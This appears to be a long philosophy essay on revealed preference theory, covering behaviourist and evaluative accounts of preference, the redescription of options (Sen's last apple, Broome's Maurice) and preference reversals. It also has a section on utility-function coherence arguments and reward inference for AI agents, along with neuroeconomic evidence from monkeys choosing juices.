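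The problem also arises outside games. Someone votes for a candidate because she wants that candidate to win, but no single voter chooses the winner. Hausman adds that her past votes help us predict her next one only to the extent that they are evidence of which policies and personalities she prefers. If a preference is only a pattern in her votes, it is hard to see how it could extend to two candidates who have never run before.

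Clarke gives the natural reply that preferences are patterns in what people would choose in certain circumstances, including ones that never arise. It doesn't matter that Ben will order, because we can ask what Ana would order if it were up to her.

This works well for many games. If Ana moved second in the prisoner's dilemma and knew that Ben had cooperated, she would face a direct choice between $4 and $3. That is better than asking whether she would accept $4 rather than $3 from a stranger, because taking the $4 would still mean exploiting Ben. We can also ask what she would do if she knew that he had defected. If she would defect both times, she ranks $4 above $3 and $1 above nothing, which is enough to explain why she defects in the original game.

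Voting is less straightforward because a voter who wants one party to win might still refuse to decide the election by herself, thinking nobody should have that power. Her refusal wouldn't show that she has no preference about the result. We need a hypothetical situation that gives her control of the outcome without changing what she wants, and it is hard to specify one without mentioning what she wants.

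Clarke accepts this consequence. He excludes circumstances that are too far-fetched, and he stipulates that a circumstance is not too far-fetched if the agent's everyday preferences are the same in it as they actually are. He therefore claims only that economists who assign preferences are describing hypothetical choices in shorthand, not that preferences reduce to something non-mental. He compares their models to a map on which a blue line stands for a motorway. The map doesn't imply that motorways are blue lines, and economists can likewise use "preference" as shorthand for choices without thinking that everyday preferences are choices.

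Galen Strawson described an even harder case for accounts based on hypothetical choice in his 1994 book *Mental Reality*. He imagined "weather watchers", intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a great interest in the weather. They have beliefs, feelings and desires, but they can't act and have no dispositions to behave in any way. One of them might hope for sunshine and be disappointed by rain. If such creatures are possible, they can prefer sun to rain without choosing anything.

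A behaviourist could say that a weather watcher prefers sun if it would choose sun, given the power to control the weather. But the creature would need a very different body to choose anything, and perhaps a different mind. If gaining the power to act would make it love storms, its hypothetical choice of storms would be poor evidence of what it prefers now. If we require its preferences to stay the same, the hypothetical choice no longer explains what it is to have them.

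Strawson's case may not be coherent. A functionalist might say that a state with no tendency to produce action under any circumstances can't be a desire, however much the creature seems to be hoping. An economist with Clarke's aims can set the case aside, because creatures that never choose have no demand curves. The case is a stronger objection to the claim that preferences in general are patterns in choice. It also counts against Hausman's thin sense of evaluation, on which preferences are rankings that influence choices. The thick sense fits the case best, at least if we drop the requirement that the evaluation helps cause a choice, because a weather watcher could take sunshine to be better than rain.

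The appeal to hypothetical choices therefore succeeds for most of the games and markets that economists study. But the behaviourist must give up the idea that choices reveal preferences to an observer, since many of the relevant choices will never be made. And when the hypothetical situation is remote, it seems we can describe it properly only if we already know what the agent prefers.

### Preference as a cause of choice

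If someone asks why Ana ordered coffee, we might answer that she prefers it to tea. On the simplest behavioural account, this means that she ordered coffee because she ordered coffee. Nothing causes itself, so her preference can't cause her choice. Beck objects that economists often use preferences to give causal explanations, and that these explanations make no sense on the behavioural account.

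Binmore accepts the conclusion and thinks it is a mistake to explain choices by preferences or utilities. Vredenburgh replied in 2020 that preferences can explain choices without causing them. She argues that the objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. In her view, they should say instead that we explain facts by unifying them, that is, by deriving many of them from a few patterns.

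Suppose, for example, that Ana has a strict ranking of ten drinks. There are 1,013 menus that contain at least two of them, and the ranking determines what she takes from each. When we say she took coffee on Monday because it is at the top of her ranking, we connect Monday's order with over a thousand other choices she makes or would make. This tells us more than that she ordered coffee, so the explanation isn't circular.

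The reply depends on a disputed theory of explanation. A familiar objection to that theory is that we can derive a fact from something that doesn't explain it. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, we can derive Ana's ranking from her choices as easily as her choices from her ranking. Unificationists have tried to answer this objection, for example by arguing that derivations from causes to effects unify more facts overall. Even if they succeed, anyone who gives this reply accepts that preferences in the behavioural sense don't cause choices, so the reply can't vindicate economists who say that they do.

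Some philosophers have tried to show that such preferences can be causes. On the interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y if we could change Y by intervening on X. One choice can cause another in this sense. In Beck's example, turning on the gas leads someone to pick up a lighter. So perhaps Ana's choice of coffee over tea causes her to prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea, as the independence condition seems to require.

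Beck replies that an intervention must change the supposed cause directly, without changing its usual causes. Suppose somebody jogs Ana's arm as she reaches for the coffee, and she ends up with the tea. We have no reason to think she will now choose the coin toss for tea. Whatever made her reach for the coffee is still there and will lead her to choose the coin toss for coffee. The two choices have a common cause inside her, and the first doesn't cause the second. A behaviourist could insist that a proper intervention on Ana's choice would also change its cause inside her, but Beck thinks it would then be unclear how behaviourism differs from functionalism.

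Beck's argument seems correct about single choices. It is weaker if a preference is a disposition to choose, because jogging Ana's arm doesn't change her disposition. Vredenburgh's *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* treats a preference as a disposition to make the same choice in the same type of context. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation.

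In her version, two groups, dogs and cats, live on a grid with at most one animal in each cell. An animal stays put if the share of its neighbours that belong to its own group is at or above a set threshold. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty cell where this condition holds. With a threshold of 40 per cent, for example, a dog with eight neighbours stays if four of them are dogs and moves if only three are. When the groups are about the same size, the animals segregate if the threshold is above one third and stay mixed at random if it is below.

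Changing the threshold can therefore change the pattern, which makes the threshold a cause of the pattern on a counterfactual theory of causation. The threshold is only a rule about when to move, and the model includes no psychology. Some animals might dislike the other group, while others might enjoy a mixed neighbourhood as long as they have some company of their own kind. If their thresholds are the same, the model produces the same result. Vredenburgh concludes that the disposition to move explains segregation better than the motives do, because the disposition makes the difference to the pattern.

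One worry is that nobody could change all the thresholds without changing other things. A school programme that encouraged friendlier attitudes might lower the threshold for some people and raise it for others who resented the programme. Vredenburgh answers that an intervention only has to be logically possible. We can still say that the moon's position affects the tides, even though nobody can move the moon.

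She concedes, however, that the dispositional reply works better for large patterns than for single choices. A family's reasons for moving usually explain the move better than their disposition to move does, and may also help us predict what they would do with options they have never faced. So the reply gives economists causal explanations of segregation or market demand, but gives much less support to the claim that Ana ordered coffee because she prefers it.

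The dispositional reply also brings back Beck's question about functionalism. If a preference is a disposition that causes behaviour and many different mechanisms can underlie it, a functionalist will call it a mental state. Vredenburgh responds that functionalism attributes minds to things that intuitively don't have them, so it is a weak basis for calling these dispositions mental. She adds that some of these dispositions don't belong to the agent alone. Herbert Simon described an ant whose path home across a beach is complicated because it has to go around pebbles and small dunes. A scientist may be unable to separate the ant's contribution to the path from the beach's. Similarly, competition may force a firm to maximize profit whatever its managers want.

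These examples show that behaviour can follow a stable rule for reasons that have little to do with the agent's psychology. But they don't support the claim that a preference is only a pattern in choices. If the disposition causes the pattern, it must be distinct from the pattern, even if part of the disposition is outside the agent. The resulting view is very close to Guala's, and Vredenburgh acknowledges that his account inspired her defence.

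A behaviourist who wants to avoid this can say that the context causes the choice, and that a preference only describes how choices depend on contexts. Clarke's view of economics fits this reply well, since he thinks one of the field's main aims is to describe how prices, incomes and taxes affect what people choose. A model could do that accurately even if it were wrong about people's minds. Suppose Adam compulsively buys kitchenware he neither needs nor enjoys. A model that gives him a strong preference for kitchenware misdescribes his desires, but it may correctly predict how much he will buy.

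Beck tests this approach on Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms. Bicchieri thinks people follow a norm because they prefer to do so if they expect others to follow it and believe others expect them to follow it too. A behaviourist can rephrase this as the claim that people follow the norm only in contexts where they have these expectations. Beck objects that the context then includes mental states, which behaviourists wanted to avoid. As with Thoma's view of options, this objection works only against those who wanted to avoid all mental states.

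Beck's other objection is about evidence, and uses a second example of Guala's. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and he regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't contribute even if everyone else did. Tony's regret is a good reason to think that he would contribute if he expected others to. If preferences are states that motivate people, the explanation is that his regret is evidence about his motives. Beck thinks a behaviourist has no such explanation.

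Clarke's account offers a partial answer. He imagines researchers who spend a year studying how twenty people choose between different quantities of Coke and Pepsi, then summarize each person's choices in a single score. They discover that the electrical response of a person's skin while drinking Coke predicts the score very well, so they use it to estimate the scores of a thousand more people. The scores still describe only choices, even when the researchers estimate them from biological evidence. A behaviourist could likewise treat regret as a sign that has accompanied certain choices in the past.

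But the researchers needed a year of data before they could rely on the skin test. Even if we had never compared anyone's regrets with their later choices, we would expect Tony to contribute if his neighbours did, because we take his regret to show that he wanted the fair to happen.

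## How any behaviour can be made to fit some ordering

On the behavioural account, Ana has preferences if her choices fit an ordering of options. To check whether they fit, we have to decide what counts as the same option on two occasions. If we may divide options as finely as we like, every pattern of choice fits some ordering, so we learn nothing about an agent by learning that its choices fit one.

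### The last apple

The best-known example comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. So she takes apple 1 from {nothing, apple 1, apple 2} but not from {nothing, apple 1}. This violates contraction, which requires her to keep choosing an option when other options are removed. Sen concluded that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". In his view, we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

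One repair is to describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple in the basket is a different option from taking one of two apples. The guest can then rank taking one of two above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu turn this into a general method in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009). They pair each option with the menu it comes from, and treat two pairs as different only if the chooser's own criteria distinguish them.

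Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original options and list the combinations of menu and option that a norm forbids. Here the norm forbids taking apple 1 when it is the only apple. The guest's choice then has to rank at least as high as every permitted option, so she can rank taking an apple above taking nothing on every menu.

Both repairs fit her choices, but they differ as Hausman and Sen do over commitment. On the first, she prefers to leave the last apple, while on the second, she prefers the apple but leaves it because of a norm.

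Some violations of contraction come from what the agent infers from the menu, not from a norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a customer orders fish when the menu lists only fish and steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. He thinks that only good restaurants serve such things, and he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak. The longer menu changed what he believed about the steak, so an economist who describes options as the agent understands them will already treat steak on the longer menu as a different option. The apple is a harder case, because the guest learns nothing new about the first apple from the second, and nobody can state her rule without mentioning what else is in the basket.

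The problem with both repairs is that they can make any choice rule fit some ordering. No ordering of the three drinks produces the rule that selects coffee from {coffee, tea} and tea from {coffee, tea, water}. But we can treat "coffee from the menu of two" and "coffee from the menu of three" as different options, and do the same for tea. An ordering with the selected options on a top row and all the others on a bottom row then reproduces the rule exactly. No option now appears on more than one menu, so the rule can't violate contraction, and the same method works for every choice rule.

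Norms can also make any behaviour fit an ordering. If a norm forbids every option on each menu that the agent doesn't choose, her choices fit indifference between all the options. Bossert and Suzumura allow any set of prohibitions that leaves at least one permitted option on every menu, though they don't suggest that every such norm is sensible.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues think redescription does not refute Sen's point. We accept the distinction between the last apple and other apples because we know why the guest left the last one. If we didn't know her reasons, we would have no more grounds for that distinction than for the split between two kinds of coffee.

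### Which differences count

Broome made this a problem for the theory of rationality in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains just to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, yet his explanation makes some sense. If we distinguish staying home after turning down Rome from staying home after turning down the mountains, the cycle disappears:

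home (Rome refused) ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home (mountains refused).

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that the same manoeuvre works for someone without such an excuse. Herb wants only a high return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, so he also prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split "Fiat" into two outcomes, as we did with "home", Herb's preferences become transitive too. If this is always allowed, the transitivity requirement doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

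Broome aimed the argument at followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he distinguishes extreme Humeans, who stop there, from moderate ones, who add that some patterns of preference are irrational. Most decision theorists who defend transitivity would like to be moderate. Broome argues that they can't be, because a requirement of consistency rules out no pattern of preference unless there is a limit on how finely we may divide outcomes.

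Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, that makes it a worse outcome, and Maurice may treat it as distinct from staying home when the alternative is something else. In a second version, Broome lets people divide outcomes freely but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one. Both versions reintroduce evaluation, because we have to judge which differences are worth caring about before we can say whether anyone is consistent.

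Broome's test depends on what it is rational to care about, whereas preferences on Hausman's evaluative account depend on what the agent does care about. A behaviourist could avoid relying on either by following Thoma and including in the description of each option any feature that would change the agent's choice. But the presence of Volkswagen changes Herb's choice, so his preferences would pass as transitive. Thoma can accept this if she only wants to describe Herb, but then she can't use transitivity to criticise him.

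Broome's limit is hard to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice is no longer worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes staying home a worse outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat doesn't count too. If it doesn't, we need a reason to exclude some feelings and not others, and we can't get one from the requirement of consistency.

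James Dreier tried to save the moderate Humean in 1996 with a test that relies only on Maurice's own attitudes. We ask him to compare mountaineering with staying home as it would be if Rome had been the alternative. If he prefers staying home in that case, he cares about what he turns down, and his cycle is only apparent. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care, he is irrational. Maurice could never face this choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning it down. A behaviourist therefore can't use the test without appealing to remote hypothetical choices.

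In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) objects that Dreier's test also classes some reasonable people as irrational. Mauricette has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice, but only because going to Italy makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Rome is therefore the option that needs to be split for her, and she may well prefer mountaineering to staying home in any circumstances. Dreier could ask about every comparison of this kind, but people would then have to go through a long list of impossible choices to show that they are rational. Mamou thinks that decision theory takes for granted a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should explain which descriptions meet that standard. Filipović would rather keep the coarse descriptions and give up the idea that transitivity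 applies to every kind of decision.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another response is to accept that every agent fits the theory, and to use the theory to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires rather than as a standard the agent might fail to meet. This is reasonable for someone who wants to describe behaviour, but some descriptions are still much better than others. If we distinguish the last apple from other apples, we can predict that the guest will leave the last pear tomorrow, but if we treat every option as unique to its menu, we can't predict anything about a menu we haven't seen.

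### A utility function for any policy

The same trick works for machines. Let π be a deterministic policy, which picks each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. A history is a full record of observations and actions, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T). Define

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one π picks at that point, and 0 otherwise.

If the drinks robot follows π, its history will have a utility of 1 whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, since 1 is the highest possible value, and any policy that might depart from π does worse. The robot therefore maximizes expected utility, even if it only ever twitches its arm. If a policy is random, we can give every history a utility of 0, and the policy will do as well as any other.

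We need to know the whole policy before we can write this function down, so it can't help us predict what the robot will do. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern don't rule the function out. They restrict how an agent would rank lotteries at a single moment, whereas a robot goes through only one history and never faces the same choice between whole histories twice.

This matters for an argument about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that agents who violate the axioms of decision theory do things that are plainly wasteful by their own standards, such as paying for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Strong enough optimization should remove any waste that humans could spot, so a highly optimized agent should look to us like a maximizer of expected utility. Some people have concluded from this that such an agent will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence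 arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Rohin Shah replied that the last step doesn't follow. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. The twitching robot, for example, maximizes a utility function but isn't goal-directed.

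In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo took up the dispute by asking what an agent assigns utility to. Consider an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If it assigns utility to whole histories, it may prefer histories that contain round trips. It looks incoherent only if it assigns utility to states of the world at a single moment, because it has then paid $150 to end up where it started.

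Ngo knows of no theorem that requires utilities to be about momentary states, and thinks such a requirement would exclude some good goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single moment with enough evidence to show whether this happened. Even the traveller's trip may not be a clear case, since the traveller comes back older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, which is strictly speaking a state it has never been in before. We call the trip a waste because we ignore such differences, but the axioms don't require us to ignore them. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions of coherence, but stood by the broad argument.

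The replies mostly accept Shah's logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace argues that coherence arguments do create some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Training could create such pressure. A robot could in principle be built to value circling, but the drinks robot loses points for wasted time, so its training will tend to remove policies that go round in circles.

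That is a good reason to expect goal-directed machines, but it assumes that their training mainly rewards outcomes, or that the agent mainly cares about them. If an engineer instead rewarded a machine for copying a fixed sequence of twitches, optimization would produce a machine that copies those twitches well.

With that premise, coherence has some content. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a world without chance in which only the state at some final time has value. Suppose the robot can end the day in the coffee room or at the charger, and can reach either from wherever it starts. From the kitchen it goes to the coffee room, and from the hall it goes to the charger. The first choice is optimal only if the coffee room is worth at least as much as the charger, and the second only if the charger is worth at least as much as the coffee room. The robot's policy is therefore optimal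 only if the two places are worth the same. Anyone who thinks the robot prefers one of them is either wrong or assuming that it also cares about something besides where it ends up.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Engineers often want to infer a reward function from what a person does, so that a machine can pursue the same goal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that this problem never has a unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility function fits any record of purchases.

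Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice. Other ambiguities disappear if we can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments, much as we can find out how Ana ranks tea and water by taking coffee off the menu. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a harder problem, which arises because people make mistakes. To infer what a person wants, we also need to know how she gets from what she wants to what she does. They represent this with a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function explain a person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, returns her actual policy.

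Suppose Ana orders coffee every morning when she could have tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea |
|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Orders coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In the first row Ana wants coffee and gets it. In the second she always chooses what she wants least, and in the third she doesn't care. More observations won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know her entire policy, that is, what she would do in every situation. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. This could be a serious problem for an assistant that tries to give Ana what she wants. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best possible result is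 at least half as large as the worst shortfall any policy could have.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out the perverse explanation by preferring simpler ones, which is how scientists usually reject explanations that seem absurd. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to work out her policy. The three in the table contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. Whatever the true explanation is, we can also reverse both its planner and its reward function to get one in which Ana hates everything she loves, and this takes only a few more symbols to write.

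Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the true explanation is considerably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. But the argument about reversal raises a problem even without the conjecture, and it holds in any language that can express two minus signs briefly.

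A strict behaviourist might not be worried, because Ana chooses coffee over tea in every row of the table and so, on the behavioural account, prefers coffee in every row. The rows differ only in how they divide her policy into a planner and a reward. But then we can never say that Ana chose badly by her own standards. To say that she meant to order tea and pressed the wrong button, we have to distinguish what she wants from how she pursues it, and her policy alone doesn't determine how to separate the two.

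On the functional account, it may be possible to separate an agent's preferences from how it pursues them by looking inside the agent, if one part stores rewards and another part searches for actions. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest making assumptions about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. They call these "normative assumptions" and point out that people must already share some, since we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Lewis's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind.

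### What a reward on states and actions can express

Another way to restore content is to limit what rewards can depend on. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the current state and action, not on the whole history. In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express.

A small example shows why. Suppose the robot serves one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon, and its owner doesn't mind which drink it serves as long as it serves the same one both times. The state tells the robot only whether it is morning or afternoon. Let m(C) and m(T) be the rewards for serving coffee and tea in the morning, and n(C) and n(T) the rewards in the afternoon. Then

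[m(C) + n(C)] + [m(T) + n(T)] = [m(C) + n(T)] + [m(T) + n(C)].

The left side adds up the totals for the two policies the owner likes, and the right side does the same for the two that mix drinks. If both of the owner's policies are optimal, each earns the maximum. The mixed policies must then average the maximum too, so they are also optimal. Therefore no choice of the four rewards can make only the owner's two policies optimal.

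This limit is easy to get around, though. If the afternoon state also records what the robot served in the morning, the engineer can give a point for a matching drink. As with the last apple, a finer description makes the behaviour fit. If the state includes the whole history, every policy again maximizes some reward function.

The limit still allows any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, because every such policy is optimal for some reward, such as one point each time the robot follows the policy. It rules out only a policy that does different things in the same state and is better than all the alternatives. If the robot alternates between coffee and tea in a state that doesn't record the last drink, and alternating is optimal, then serving coffee every time must be optimal too.

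### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A goal is more informative when it can be stated much more briefly than the behaviour it accounts for. Suppose a robot and a cup can each be in any of 100 places. A table with one instruction for each combination has 10,000 entries, but "go to the cup by the shortest route" covers all of them if we add a map and a method for finding routes. A robot that follows this rule seems to have a goal in a way that a robot with 10,000 arbitrary instructions doesn't.

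Armstrong and Mindermann's result is consistent with this, but it limits what we can conclude. The short program for the robot's behaviour might consist of a goal and a route-finder, yet we can relabel the whole program as an indifferent planner while adding almost nothing to its length. So a short program can be evidence that the behaviour has the structure of a pursuit, but to say what the robot is pursuing, we also have to specify how goals lead to actions.

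In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a test along these lines, which gives Dennett's intentional stance a mathematical form. They describe a system either as a device that maps inputs to outputs or as an agent that optimizes a function. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead measures how well a particular utility function predicts what a system does. Real agents are rarely perfect, so the paper uses a range of models, one for each level of expected utility a policy could reach. Each model reaches its level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

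The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the cheese is equally often on either side and the mouse can see it. The models then differ only in the probability q of going towards the cheese. If the mouse actually does so a fraction k of the time, its score in bits is the highest value, over all q, of

k log₂ q + (1 − k) log₂(1 − q) + 1.

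The best model is the one with q = k. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1, one that gets it nine times in ten scores about 0.53, and one that gets it half the time scores 0. A mouse that always goes left also scores 0, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict it.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1. This makes sense if we are measuring whether the mouse gets or misses the cheese by accident, but the paper acknowledges that one might want to give such a mouse a negative score. That would separate seeking cheese from avoiding it, provided we assume the mouse isn't running away from cheese it is trying to get.

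The score also depends on which utility functions we allow. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese, but it would score a full bit for a utility function that gives 1 for going left and −1 for going right. If we allow utility functions like that, we can find a goal for any mouse with fixed habits.

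## Whether people, animals and brains compare options by value

A preference ordering can fit everything an agent does even if the agent has never compared the options in it. That is no problem for the behavioural account, but the evaluative account is about how the agent evaluates the options. If people often choose without rating one option above another, the evaluative account applies to fewer choices than economists want to explain.

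### Coffee without a comparison

In Thoma's example, Ana drinks coffee on most mornings and tea before meetings. Her choices fit one preference ordering only if her options are described as finely as "coffee on a day with no meeting". A modeller can't avoid this by calling her indifferent between the drinks, because then a small nuisance should change her choice, yet she would still make the same drink if her flatmate had left it in the wrong cupboard. The options may also have to specify how good the coffee in the house is, whether the milk is running out, whether Ana is late, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

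Ana may never have compared such options. Suppose she gets up half asleep on a day without meetings, thinks only of delicious coffee and makes some. If someone asks her later, she may work out that coffee was better than tea in those circumstances, but this comparison comes too late to have caused her choice. Thoma finds support for this description in psychology. Feelings can lead to a choice fairly directly. In a model called decision field theory, a person considers one feature of an option at a time, keeps a running total and decides when it reaches a threshold, possibly before considering everything that could have changed her mind.

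Thoma argues that Ana's choices could fit an ordering well even if she doesn't weigh everything up, because people can learn or evolve habits that avoid harmful inconsistencies. For example, the thought of a meeting may simply block Ana's usual impulse to make coffee. Thoma doesn't mind if we call this an unconscious weighing of taste against nerves. But the weighing could lead straight to a choice, and she sees nothing gained by adding a finely specified attitude in between. Ana isn't being unreasonable either, since she makes coffee for a reason, its taste, and coffee may well serve her desires best overall.

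Beck replies to this argument from simplicity that if a thin explanation were a reason to drop the ranking, we would have to drop it even if Ana had spent an hour comparing the drinks. On Hausman's account, people always choose by their total rankings, given their beliefs, so "She ranked coffee higher" is a thin explanation of a single choice whether or not she compared them.

A preference explains more when it covers many choices, because it rules out some of the mechanisms that could have produced them. Beck gives the example of an economist who observes Ana only on free days. Beck compares this kind of explanation to what the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call a program explanation, which cites a general property that ensures some suitable cause is at work, without identifying the cause.

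This is a good defence of the functional account, which allows that Ana's preference might be an impulse that meetings can block. It is a weaker defence of the evaluative account. In the thick sense of evaluation, Ana has to judge coffee to be better, and an impulse isn't a judgement. In the thin sense, she needs a ranking that influences her choice, but an impulse with a block looks more like the drinks robot's separate instructions than its stored list.

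### Two ways of asking

Psychologists have also asked people to compare options outright, and the answers depend on how they ask. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99 per cent, $4 | 1 per cent, $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33 per cent, $16 | 67 per cent, $2 | $3.94 |

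People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people (73 per cent) contradicted themselves every time they chose the safe bet, by later putting a higher price on the long shot.

Suppose Ana chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but asks $3 to sell the safe bet and $5 to sell the long shot. She then prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $3, and is indifferent between $3 and the safe bet. No ordering fits all of this. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that because a price is a sum of money, people naming one start from the sum they could win and don't reduce it enough for the low chance of winning, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chances.

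The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results in 1979. They suspected, among other things, that people had been careless because too little was at stake, so they paid one group according to a decision picked at random. To encourage honest prices, they drew a random offer after a seller had named her price. She received the offer if it was at least as high as her price, and otherwise she played the bet. But the reversals became more common. People who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time when their pay was fixed, and 70 per cent of the time when it depended on their decisions. Those who had chosen the long shot reversed only 11 to 13 per cent of the time, a difference that is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

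Other economists later pointed out that random offers give people a reason to state honest prices only if their preferences satisfy conditions such as independence. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman avoided that assumption and still found reversals, which occurred mostly because people priced long shots too high.

Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people construct their preferences. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe this as the view that the brain doesn't store values ready for use. Instead, people work out a preference when a choice or a question requires one, and their method depends on the task. If they give the same answer many times, that may only mean that the process tends to produce the same result.

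A behaviourist has to count the prices as choices, because under Grether and Plott's rules someone who asks $5 for a bet has chosen to play it rather than accept $4, and to accept $6 rather than play it. He could treat a bet for sale and a bet to play as different options, but the same move would make any behaviour count as consistent. Hausman's account can accommodate preferences that people make up on the spot, since he allows a total ranking to take two seconds. It has more trouble explaining why preferences change between tasks, because he needs rankings to be roughly stable and independent of context if they are to predict anything. Ana may well evaluate the bets each time, but no single evaluation explains both of her answers.

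### Neurons and the value of juice

In 2011 Ivo Vlaev and colleagues arranged theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end, the brain computes a value for each option separately and picks the option with the highest value. At the other end, it compares the options directly, for example by checking which is cheaper, and may not compute any values. In theories between these two, the brain computes a value for each option, but that value depends heavily on the other options.

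The best-known evidence for separate values comes from monkeys choosing between juices. If a monkey takes one drop of juice A about as often as three drops of juice B, experimenters infer that a drop of A is worth three drops of B to it. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found neurons whose activity followed values inferred in this way in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. According to Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006), these neurons put different goods on a common scale. Their activity didn't depend on whether a juice was offered on the left or the right. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) reports that some of them are also "menu-invariant". In its restaurant example, they would respond to steak the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster. An animal that always took the option with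 the highest such value would choose transitively, because each option's value would stay the same whatever the alternative.

If this reading is right, the monkeys have evaluative representations, which are internal states that represent how favourable something is to the animal rather than a descriptive feature such as its colour. That is close to what the evaluative account requires in the thin sense.

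Hayden and Niv doubt this interpretation. They accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but deny that it normally chooses by them. Experimenters infer a juice's value from the monkey's choices, so anything that influences those choices, such as attention, will tend to correlate with the inferred value. Some neurons in the region become more active as value rises, but others become less active, and most show no relationship. With only three juices, a neuron that registers which juice is on offer may by chance respond most to the best and least to the worst.

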